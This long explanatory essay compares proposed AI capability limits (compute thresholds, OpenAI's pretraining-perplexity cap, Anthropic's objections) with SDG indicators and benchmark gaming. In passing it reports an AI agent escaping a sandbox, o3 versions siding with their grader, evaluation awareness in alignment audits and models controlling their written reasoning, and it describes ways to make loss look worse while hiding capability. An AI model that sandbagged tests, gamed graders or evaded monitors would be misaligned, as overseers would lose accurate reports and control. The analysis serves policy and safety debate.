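By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. If 30,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would pass the EU threshold in just under 10 days and the Californian one in about 96.

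| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What it triggers | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework |
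| Who can change it | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department, due to begin by January 2027 |
| Timetable | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | In force from January 2026 |

In the EU, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users or its benchmark results. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the rules don't cover a model below it, however capable it is.

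Compute is a useful proxy because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an auditor can trace that use through chips and electricity bills. But compute only measures what goes into a model. The AI Act allows for this problem by requiring the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

### Frontier models below the threshold

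In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (Synced), reports that, according to McCandlish's post, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. He said these included models that had advanced the frontier.

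The evidence for this comes only from two executives at Anthropic, so their accounts aren't independent. One of them, chief science officer Jared Kaplan, supported the statement in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Synced reports that he argued that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. But Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which would bring more of its own models under the rules, so it has no obvious reason to understate its compute.

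SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, so a model could exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations even if its original run did not. A developer with a single model above the threshold is a frontier developer under the law and must report incidents, but it must publish a report on release only for the models above the threshold. It could therefore release its best model without that report if that model were below the threshold.

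Proxy drift can happen without anyone cheating. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The new model would fall well below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ would offset about two years of this drift.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also use it to run experiments and generate training data. A limit on a company's total compute would cover that work, unlike a threshold for a single training run.

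### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is closer to what the model can do than training compute is. Developers usually measure it only after pretraining, the first of two main training stages, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

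Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. With invented probabilities for two models, and each word as one token, it goes like this:

| Next word | Weaker model: probability | Negative log | Stronger model: probability | Negative log |
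|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 20% | 1.61 | 40% | 0.92 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Average (loss) | | 1.54 | | 1.07 |

This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which gives 4.6 for the weaker model and 2.9 for the stronger one. On average, the weaker model's uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among 4.6 equally likely words. The figures AI companies publish are nearly always the loss.

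OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code that it had excluded from their training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, compared with 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the unreleased model. On this scale, only a small change separates a 2022 chatbot from a system that produces new mathematics.

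Losses for different companies' models aren't directly comparable, partly because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models both give a word a 25% chance. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39 per token. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, so its average loss is 0.69 per token. The second model's loss is half as large, even though both models gave the word the same probability. A tester can remove this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

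### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use the measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki thinks new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a single number can summarise many of them. It can also still distinguish between models when their benchmark scores are too close to 100% to do so. Developers can calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, early enough to serve as a warning.

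Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would give the correct next token roughly a 50% chance, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross these limits until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

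The essay concedes four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- Comparison between companies is difficult.
- The number is remote from tests that people can act on. A loss of 0.70 doesn't tell anyone whether a model can break into a bank.
- It leaves out progress after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor. Some of any text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so it's unclear how much further the loss can fall.

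OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Eight days later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

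Unlike an IQ score, which ranks a person against other people, perplexity ranks models only against one another. A limit on superintelligence "relative to people" would therefore need a further test to show how a model with a given perplexity compares with people.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own figures, and set out three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The best documented is that loss doesn't register what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks. These are some of the figures, as Synced gives them:

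| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses come from different texts, so they can be compared only within one company. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. For comparison, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored about 16 points more than Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

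A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is more capable by 12 points. A limit based on loss alone can produce this error at any threshold.

The same gap shows up over time. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved enormously through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Someone who tracked only the loss would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. A limit set just below the loss of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's lowest at the time, would not have affected any model the company released in those years.

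### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's pairs show that models can improve without a lower loss, but there are too few pairs to show how fast. Ivanov estimated the rate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can measure their loss. The sample was 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

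Ivanov measured each model's loss before reinforcement learning, in a way that doesn't depend on how the model divides text into tokens. The capability scores came from Epoch AI's public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ivanov then fitted this equation:

capability score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c* is how many points higher a model scores for each year later it is released, at the same loss. The estimate is 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

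The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%, so if a cap had frozen the loss, open models would still have improved about half as fast as they did. After two years they would have gained about 14 points instead of 27, roughly the gain from one year without a cap.

Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, and calls that "far from given". There are several reasons to doubt it:

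- None of these developers was working under a cap. With pretraining blocked, companies would move people and compute into reinforcement learning, and progress there could speed up.
- Better pretraining may also be what makes further reinforcement learning worthwhile. In that case, gains at a fixed loss would dry up and the cap would slow progress by more than half.
- Developers of open models can train on the output of stronger closed models. Some of the 6.9 points may therefore come from better pretraining at other companies, which a cap on everyone would also have stopped.
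- All 19 are reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump that came from inventing them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months apart, had the same loss but differed by 10.5 points, a large jump. This figure can't be compared directly with Ivanov's 6.9 because, as a set of notes titled *Epoch AI* explains, Anthropic's index includes many internal benchmarks and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. But if researchers made another such advance under a cap, the cap would not slow it.

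Ivanov calculated the loss on websites, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result. This helps OpenAI on one point. Critics had suspected that its loss figures exaggerate recent progress, because they come from code and newer models train on more code.

### The faster fall in 2026

METR analysed OpenAI's 13 data points two days after Pachocki published them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio is imprecise because there are so few models after February, and Synced gives METR's range as four to ten.

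At the newer rate, OpenAI's released models would go from 0.761 to Pachocki's window at 0.70 in less than five months, and the unreleased model would get there in about two and a half months. At the older rate, the released models would have taken almost three years. If the trend holds, developers have until early 2027 to agree on a limit above that window. By comparison, the UN committee took more than two years to prepare and complete its 2025 review of the development indicators.

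METR also found that scores on Epoch's index had not accelerated nearly as much. A fall of 0.01 in the loss therefore seems to come with a smaller gain in capability than it used to. One explanation is that the fall is partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised that possibility about the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Another explanation is that developers had not yet turned the better pretrained models into better products. The two explanations have opposite implications for a cap, because under the second, capability scores would catch up later, and the fall in loss would have been the early warning that Pachocki wants.

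### The incentive to look weak

A ministry reporting enrolment and a company publishing a coding score both want a high number. A limit on AI reverses this incentive, because a company that wants to continue training benefits from looking less capable than it is. GAVI created a similar incentive in development by funding only countries below a certain income, which gave governments near the threshold a reason to make their countries look poorer.

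Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's perplexity is infinite too. Anyone would notice that, but a milder version might go unnoticed. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Each adds 69 to the total loss, so the average loss rises by about 0.07. That is more than twice the difference in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model.

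Kaplan describes methods that would look more like ordinary engineering. According to Synced, a developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other objectives to next-token prediction, or format the test text differently from the training text. Each of these can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product.

Distorting the loss this way would cost a company almost nothing, since customers don't choose a model for its low loss. A capability index is harder to push down, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor could catch the lie by rerunning the tests. If buyers and regulators used the same published score, a company that lowered it would lose sales, and one that inflated it would risk exceeding the ceiling.

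David Manheim, who classified the four variants of Goodhart's law with Scott Garrabrant, takes a milder view in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though trivial to sabotage on a known set of text. His main complaint is about fairness. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff quickly replied that this was easy to adjust for and that they had not made a specific proposal.

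Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer has hidden. A little training on the letter Z would expose the model in the example. Other cases would be harder because a company may have good reasons to replace next-token prediction with another objective, and an auditor would then have to decide whether a worse loss was a trick or a side effect.

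This is all prediction so far, because no limit on loss exists and no developer has had a reason to inflate its figures. The gains from reinforcement learning already appear in the data, so they are the stronger objection for now.

### Riskier training under a cap

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could obey the limit honestly and still put a smaller pretrained model through much more reinforcement learning, or move some next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit doesn't apply. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous way to gain capability. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a scoring flaw in just one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

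As evidence that better pretraining helps, Kaplan gives the results of an automated alignment audit of four models that went through the later training stages together. A lower score means less misbehaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit more often. Data from four models from one company aren't enough to distinguish that explanation from the one Kaplan prefers. The o3 experiments, in which later versions sided more with the grader, better support the worry about reinforcement learning.

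Leaving pretraining uncapped also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he expects monitoring models to improve as well, and concludes that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped would be more dangerous. Both risks are poorly measured, and Pachocki could reasonably weigh them the other way.

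Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants embedded evaluators to test the strongest internal models, and companies to wait some days before using a new model for AI capabilities research. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover most of this, so their positions are closer than a debate over one number suggests.

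### Whether an imperfect cap is worth having

Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accept nearly all of these objections but still support the proposal. They consider a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, though worse than other ways of slowing down.

They worry most about what they call overhang. Under a cap, researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or the limit loosened, it could apply several months of accumulated improvements at once and return to near the original trend. Someone could also steal the methods. They answer that a temporary delay still gives time for safety work, and is harmful overall only if the later burst does more harm than the delay did good. They would prefer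 to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

They reply that the point about reinforcement learning shows the cap to be incomplete, not harmful. This is right to an extent, since half the speed would be a considerable slowdown if Ivanov's figure held. But it doesn't fully answer Kaplan, who claims that companies would replace the lost progress with a riskier kind. The reply is also hard to reconcile with their own view that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

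Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Manheim's post, rejects limits on model capability as the wrong tool and prefers caps on compute or delays before deployment. Manheim would first halt all training until developers have agreed on rules. Companies can also slow down on their own, without a shared numerical limit. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Rivals cannot easily check either pause, and OpenAI says its own came "at a real competitive cost".

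Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice flagrant gaming and that developers could amend the standard over time. This requires someone outside the companies to hold the test text, compare the results and decide what counts as gaming. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily, but Pachocki's essay doesn't name a referee.

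## How hard the numbers are pushed, and when one number is enough

A perplexity limit is still a proposal, but SDG indicators have existed for about a decade, so researchers can look for their effects. A narrow indicator misinforms its readers in any case, but it distorts what governments do only if they try to improve their scores on it.

### How an indicator can change its target

Kim (2023), in *Augment the SDG indicator framework*, argues that indicators shape the outcomes they are supposed to record. Most targets have several aspects, and the few indicators assigned to them are mainly quantitative. People who work from an indicator will pursue the aspect it covers and neglect the rest. Kim warns that indicators are at risk of "powering over their targets", and that reducing the number of indicators would make this worse.

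An example from Koerber shows how this could happen. Target 17.17 is to promote public, public-private and civil society partnerships. Its indicator was meant to count the money committed to public-private and civil society partnerships, but since the 2020 review it has counted only money committed to public-private partnerships for infrastructure. A ministry that followed the indicator would look for private investors in toll roads and could ignore charities.

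Kim wants governments to negotiate the indicators together with the goals. Kim also proposes, according to Sato (2025) in *An Analytical Exploration of the Indicator Framework for Post-2030 International Development Goals*, adding indicators until they cover the most critical aspects of each target. MacFeely (2020), then a UN statistician, estimates in *Measuring the Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* that measuring the targets properly would take close to 500 indicators, about twice the current list. MacFeely gives the example of target 17.19, which combines finding alternatives to GDP with helping poor countries build up their statistical offices. The first part alone would probably need a dashboard of indicators.

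Kim describes a risk. Whether it has come about depends on how far governments steer by the indicators.

### Evidence that governments pay little attention

In 2022 a team of 61 scholars, including Kim, published an assessment of more than 3,000 studies on the political effects of the SDGs. They found changes mostly in how people talk about development, rather than in laws, policies or institutions. Governments refer to the goals in policy documents, and 176 countries had presented voluntary reviews of their progress to the UN, but there was little evidence that governments had moved substantial funding. Many governments chose the goals that suited policies they already had. Paraguay's development plan for 2030 dates from 2014, a year before the SDGs, and the government never merged the plan with the goals.

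This is good evidence that the average pressure is weak, but the studies end in April 2021 and concern the goals as a whole. A government could ignore most of the 17 goals and still work hard on one indicator that a donor or a newspaper cares about.

Koerber reports a tendency not to use the indicators at all. Koerber analysed documents from three sessions of the UN Statistical Commission and the submissions to the 2020 review, and found that the Commission increasingly accepts "alternative indicators" that countries choose for themselves. But Koerber doesn't measure how often countries do this, and writes in the limitations section that it happens "only sporadically". Many countries also keep national lists based on the global one, and those may have more influence than the global list.

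Some of Koerber's evidence suggests that governments do care about their results. China objected that the indicator on women's legal rights to land relied on ratings by UN experts instead of data from the countries themselves. An indifferent government would probably not have objected. But disputing a rating is much easier than changing a land law, so the objection is weak evidence that the indicator affects policy.

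The IAEG-SDGs believes that indicators shape policy debate and guide attention. This is compatible with the 2022 assessment, which found that the goals had changed what people say more than what they do.

### What weak pressure would mean

Suppose a water minister can afford one of two projects, each serving 100 people. Repairing a failing pipe would give all 100 clean water, but it wouldn't change the old MDG indicator, which already counted the pipe as an improved source. Drilling a borehole for people who now use a river would add 100 people to the indicator, but the water would have only a 60% chance of being clean.

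If the minister values each person who gets clean water at 1, and each person added to the indicator at an extra *v*, the repair is worth 100 and the borehole 60 + 100*v*, so the minister will drill if *v* is more than 0.4. If the indicator only fills a line in a UN report, *v* might be 0.1, and the minister will repair the pipe. If a donor pays for every person added, *v* might be 1, and the minister will drill. The indicator is equally narrow in both cases, but it distorts the decision only in the second.

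If *v* has usually been small, most of the gaps in the SDG record come from narrow measures rather than from people trying to raise the numbers. The individual cases suggest the same. Contaminated wells counted as safe water whether or not anyone was trying to raise the figure, and governments preferred remote land for parks before the area targets existed. The clearest signs of distortion come from the payments that Sandefur and Glassman studied.

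If few governments use the indicators to set policy, Kim's case against a shorter list is also weaker, because removing some indicators would lose information but would not change much policy. The SDG record would also be a poor guide to how quickly a good measure deteriorates under strong pressure, because the indicators would seldom have faced it.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

AI companies compete much more openly for their scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings, and companies advertise their high rankings.

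Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best would have looked better than it was, because each rating is partly luck. If the luck in each rating follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected advantage is:

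| Equally good versions tested | Expected overstatement of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them. That is a small difference for a user, but it can move a model several places near the top of the ranking.

Access to data may matter more. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open models together had received 29.7%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. It won 23.5% of comparisons on a test that resembles the Arena when the mixture had no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve, so it had mainly learned what Arena users ask and like.

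LMArena disputed several of the figures and replied that any developer could submit multiple versions. It also pointed out that votes keep coming in after a model's release. These new votes have no upward bias, so they gradually correct a rating that was high by luck. They don't correct for a version built to please Arena voters. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place, and the downloadable version later ranked around thirtieth. LMArena said that Meta had not followed the policy as intended, and tightened its rules. Its default ranking now adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, which removes one easy way to win votes.

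### Training compared with government policy

A minister who wants a better result on an indicator has to persuade the finance ministry, hire people and wait for the next survey. Countries report on water management roughly every three years, or about five times over the life of the SDGs. The minister also has other goals, such as re-election, and may care whether people have good drinking water.

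In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback after every attempt. The developer's wider aims affect it only through the choice of tasks and graders, so its situation is like that of a minister in the water example for whom only *v* counts. That is probably why later versions of o3 sided more with the grader in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

Developers can weaken a benchmark without training on its questions. Suppose a company builds 10,000 programming tasks in the style of SWE-bench, each with hidden tests, and trains a model on them. The model will get better at fixing bugs. It may also learn habits that satisfy hidden tests but would annoy a maintainer, such as handling only the cases a test is likely to include. Both raise the benchmark score. A search for contamination would find nothing, because the model never saw a benchmark question.

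The numbers also move at different speeds. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, whereas the share of people with safely managed water rose by six points in nine years. Much of that difference is because pipes are slow and expensive to lay, so it isn't a direct measure of how hard people push each number. But people still have less time to find the faults in an AI score before they rely on it.

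The pressure also varies among AI benchmarks. A small academic benchmark that no company advertises, and that is unlike anything models are trained on, may be under no more pressure than an obscure SDG indicator.

### The case for fewer indicators

Long lists are also a problem because many countries can't supply data for the more than 800 series in the SDG framework. Sato, a researcher at the institute of Japan's development agency, proposes a small set of core indicators that every country would have to report, a long optional list, and indicators that countries design themselves. Statistical offices could then spend their money on getting the core figures right.

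Sato (2025), in *An Approach for Identifying a Global Core Indicator Set*, tests whether a small set could stand in for the rest. The method treats each breakdown of an indicator, such as child mortality among boys, as a separate series, and works as follows:

1. Take the official data from 2000 to 2023 for the indicators with the best coverage, and drop any series that covers fewer than 100 countries. This leaves 1,033 series.
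2. Look for pairs of series, from different indicators, that put countries in nearly the same order. The rank correlation has to exceed 0.8.
3. For the most promising series, keep a link only if a simple equation based on one series explains at least 64% of the variation in the other.
4. Choose the series with links to the most indicators, then the one that adds the most new indicators, and continue until another series would add little. This produces 29 core series.
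5. Add two series for each of seven goals that the 29 represent badly, including hunger, climate and peace. The total is then 47, or 42 without repeats.

Sato scored each country on every goal, first using 1,112 series and then using the 47 series plus another 64 that the equations predict from them. To calculate a score, Sato rescaled each series so that the worst country got 0 and the best got 1, then took the average. The two sets of scores were similar for most goals.

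They matched very poorly for hunger, and poorly for gender equality, industry and inequality. The reason is clearest for hunger and inequality. Within each of these two goals, a country's results on one indicator barely predict its results on another, with average correlations of 0.01 and 0.04, so no small set can summarise them all. By contrast, many of the health indicators rise and fall together, so a few of them contain most of the information.

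The test was fairly lenient because Sato assessed the core set on data from 2015 to 2023, which had also helped to select it. A stricter test would choose the series using data from the early years and check how well they predicted the later ones. Sato also says that the core set is suitable for rough assessments of progress, not for designing policy.

Fewer indicators might also make negotiations fairer. An article published by the development agency JICA (2026) accepts Kim's point that an indicator in effect defines its goal, but draws the opposite conclusion and proposes only two or three global indicators per goal, or 34 to 51 in total. Delegations with many specialists have an advantage when they must discuss hundreds of targets and indicators, and a shorter list would reduce that advantage. Like Kim, the article recommends that governments negotiate goals and indicators together, with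 statisticians taking part.

### One score from many benchmarks

Capability indices apply a similar idea to AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that each model has a single level of ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

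A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one with an ability of 140 should score 50%, and one with an ability of 150 should score 73%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so the index can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2025 even if every benchmark from 2022 has since become too easy.

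The index's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. In its data to the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0, but their uncertainty ranges, 151.5 to 158.4 and 149.0 to 157.0, overlapped too much to show which was better. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of that period as in the two years before, a change that no single benchmark covers enough time to show. Growth in METR's separate measure, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, also sped up in 2024, though by less.

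A single score works because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In Ren and colleagues' sample, one factor captured 71% of the variation. The other 29% is partly noise and partly real differences, such as a model being better at coding than at writing. Because of those real differences, two models could roughly tie on Epoch's index and still differ clearly on Epoch's own work.

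An index is also harder to game than one benchmark. In a simple average of 40 benchmarks, inflating one score by 20 points raises the average by only half a point. But averaging doesn't remove a fault the benchmarks share. If most of them have short tasks with a single correct answer, a model that is good only at such tasks will do well on most of them.

### Correlations that may not last

Sato's core set and Epoch's index both rely on correlations from a period when nobody was trying to improve the summary itself. Child mortality can stand in for other health indicators because countries that reduced it usually improved their clinics, water and incomes too. Suppose that in the old data, each drop of 10 child deaths per 1,000 births came with a rise of 8 percentage points in the share of births attended by a skilled health worker. A country then cuts child deaths by 20 per 1,000 with a vaccination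 campaign and trains no midwives. An equation fitted to the old data would predict a 16-point rise in attended births, but the actual share would not have changed.

Sato is aware of part of this problem. The method excludes trade-offs, pairs in which one indicator gets worse as the other improves, because governments ought to try to change them and so nobody should assume they will last. The same reasoning applies to the positive links. A government that has to report only 47 figures has a reason to look for easy ways to improve them, often without improving the related indicators. Sato acknowledges that countries might act selectively or avoid awkward subjects, and suggests regular open reviews.

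In AI, loss became a less complete guide to capability once developers relied more on reinforcement learning, as Ivanov's estimate shows. The change in method was enough to shift the correlation before anyone had made loss a limit, and the developers weren't trying to mislead anyone.

If the UN adopted 47 core indicators, it could keep measuring some of the others in a rotating sample of countries and compare the results with what the core indicators predicted. That would cost far less than measuring every indicator in every country, and it would show which indicators the core set no longer predicted.

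### Rankings that survived heavy reuse

Pressure doesn't always ruin a measure. Researchers had compared image-recognition models on the same ImageNet test pictures for most of a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new pictures by the original method for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The newest models kept their lead on the new pictures, which suggests that years of competition had not merely fitted them to the old ones.

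Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each extra point on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder and that the models had not simply adapted to the old test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) found much the same in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants saw their score on one part of the test data each time they submitted, but their score on a hidden part decided the result. The two scores usually agreed closely.

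These findings suggest that a popular benchmark need not become worthless, but they may not apply fully to current language models. The image models had not trained on the test pictures, whereas language models learn from public text that may include a benchmark's answers. Kaggle's entrants also knew that a hidden score would decide the prize, which gave them a reason not to optimize for the visible one. New tasks can also change how models rank, as they did on FrontierCode.

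A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are inaccurate. Reading 80% on the old ImageNet test as a model's accuracy on new pictures would have been wrong by more than ten points, but the model with the higher score was usually the better one. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index had a similar fault. One such number is often enough for a company choosing between two coding tools, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the score itself to be accurate.
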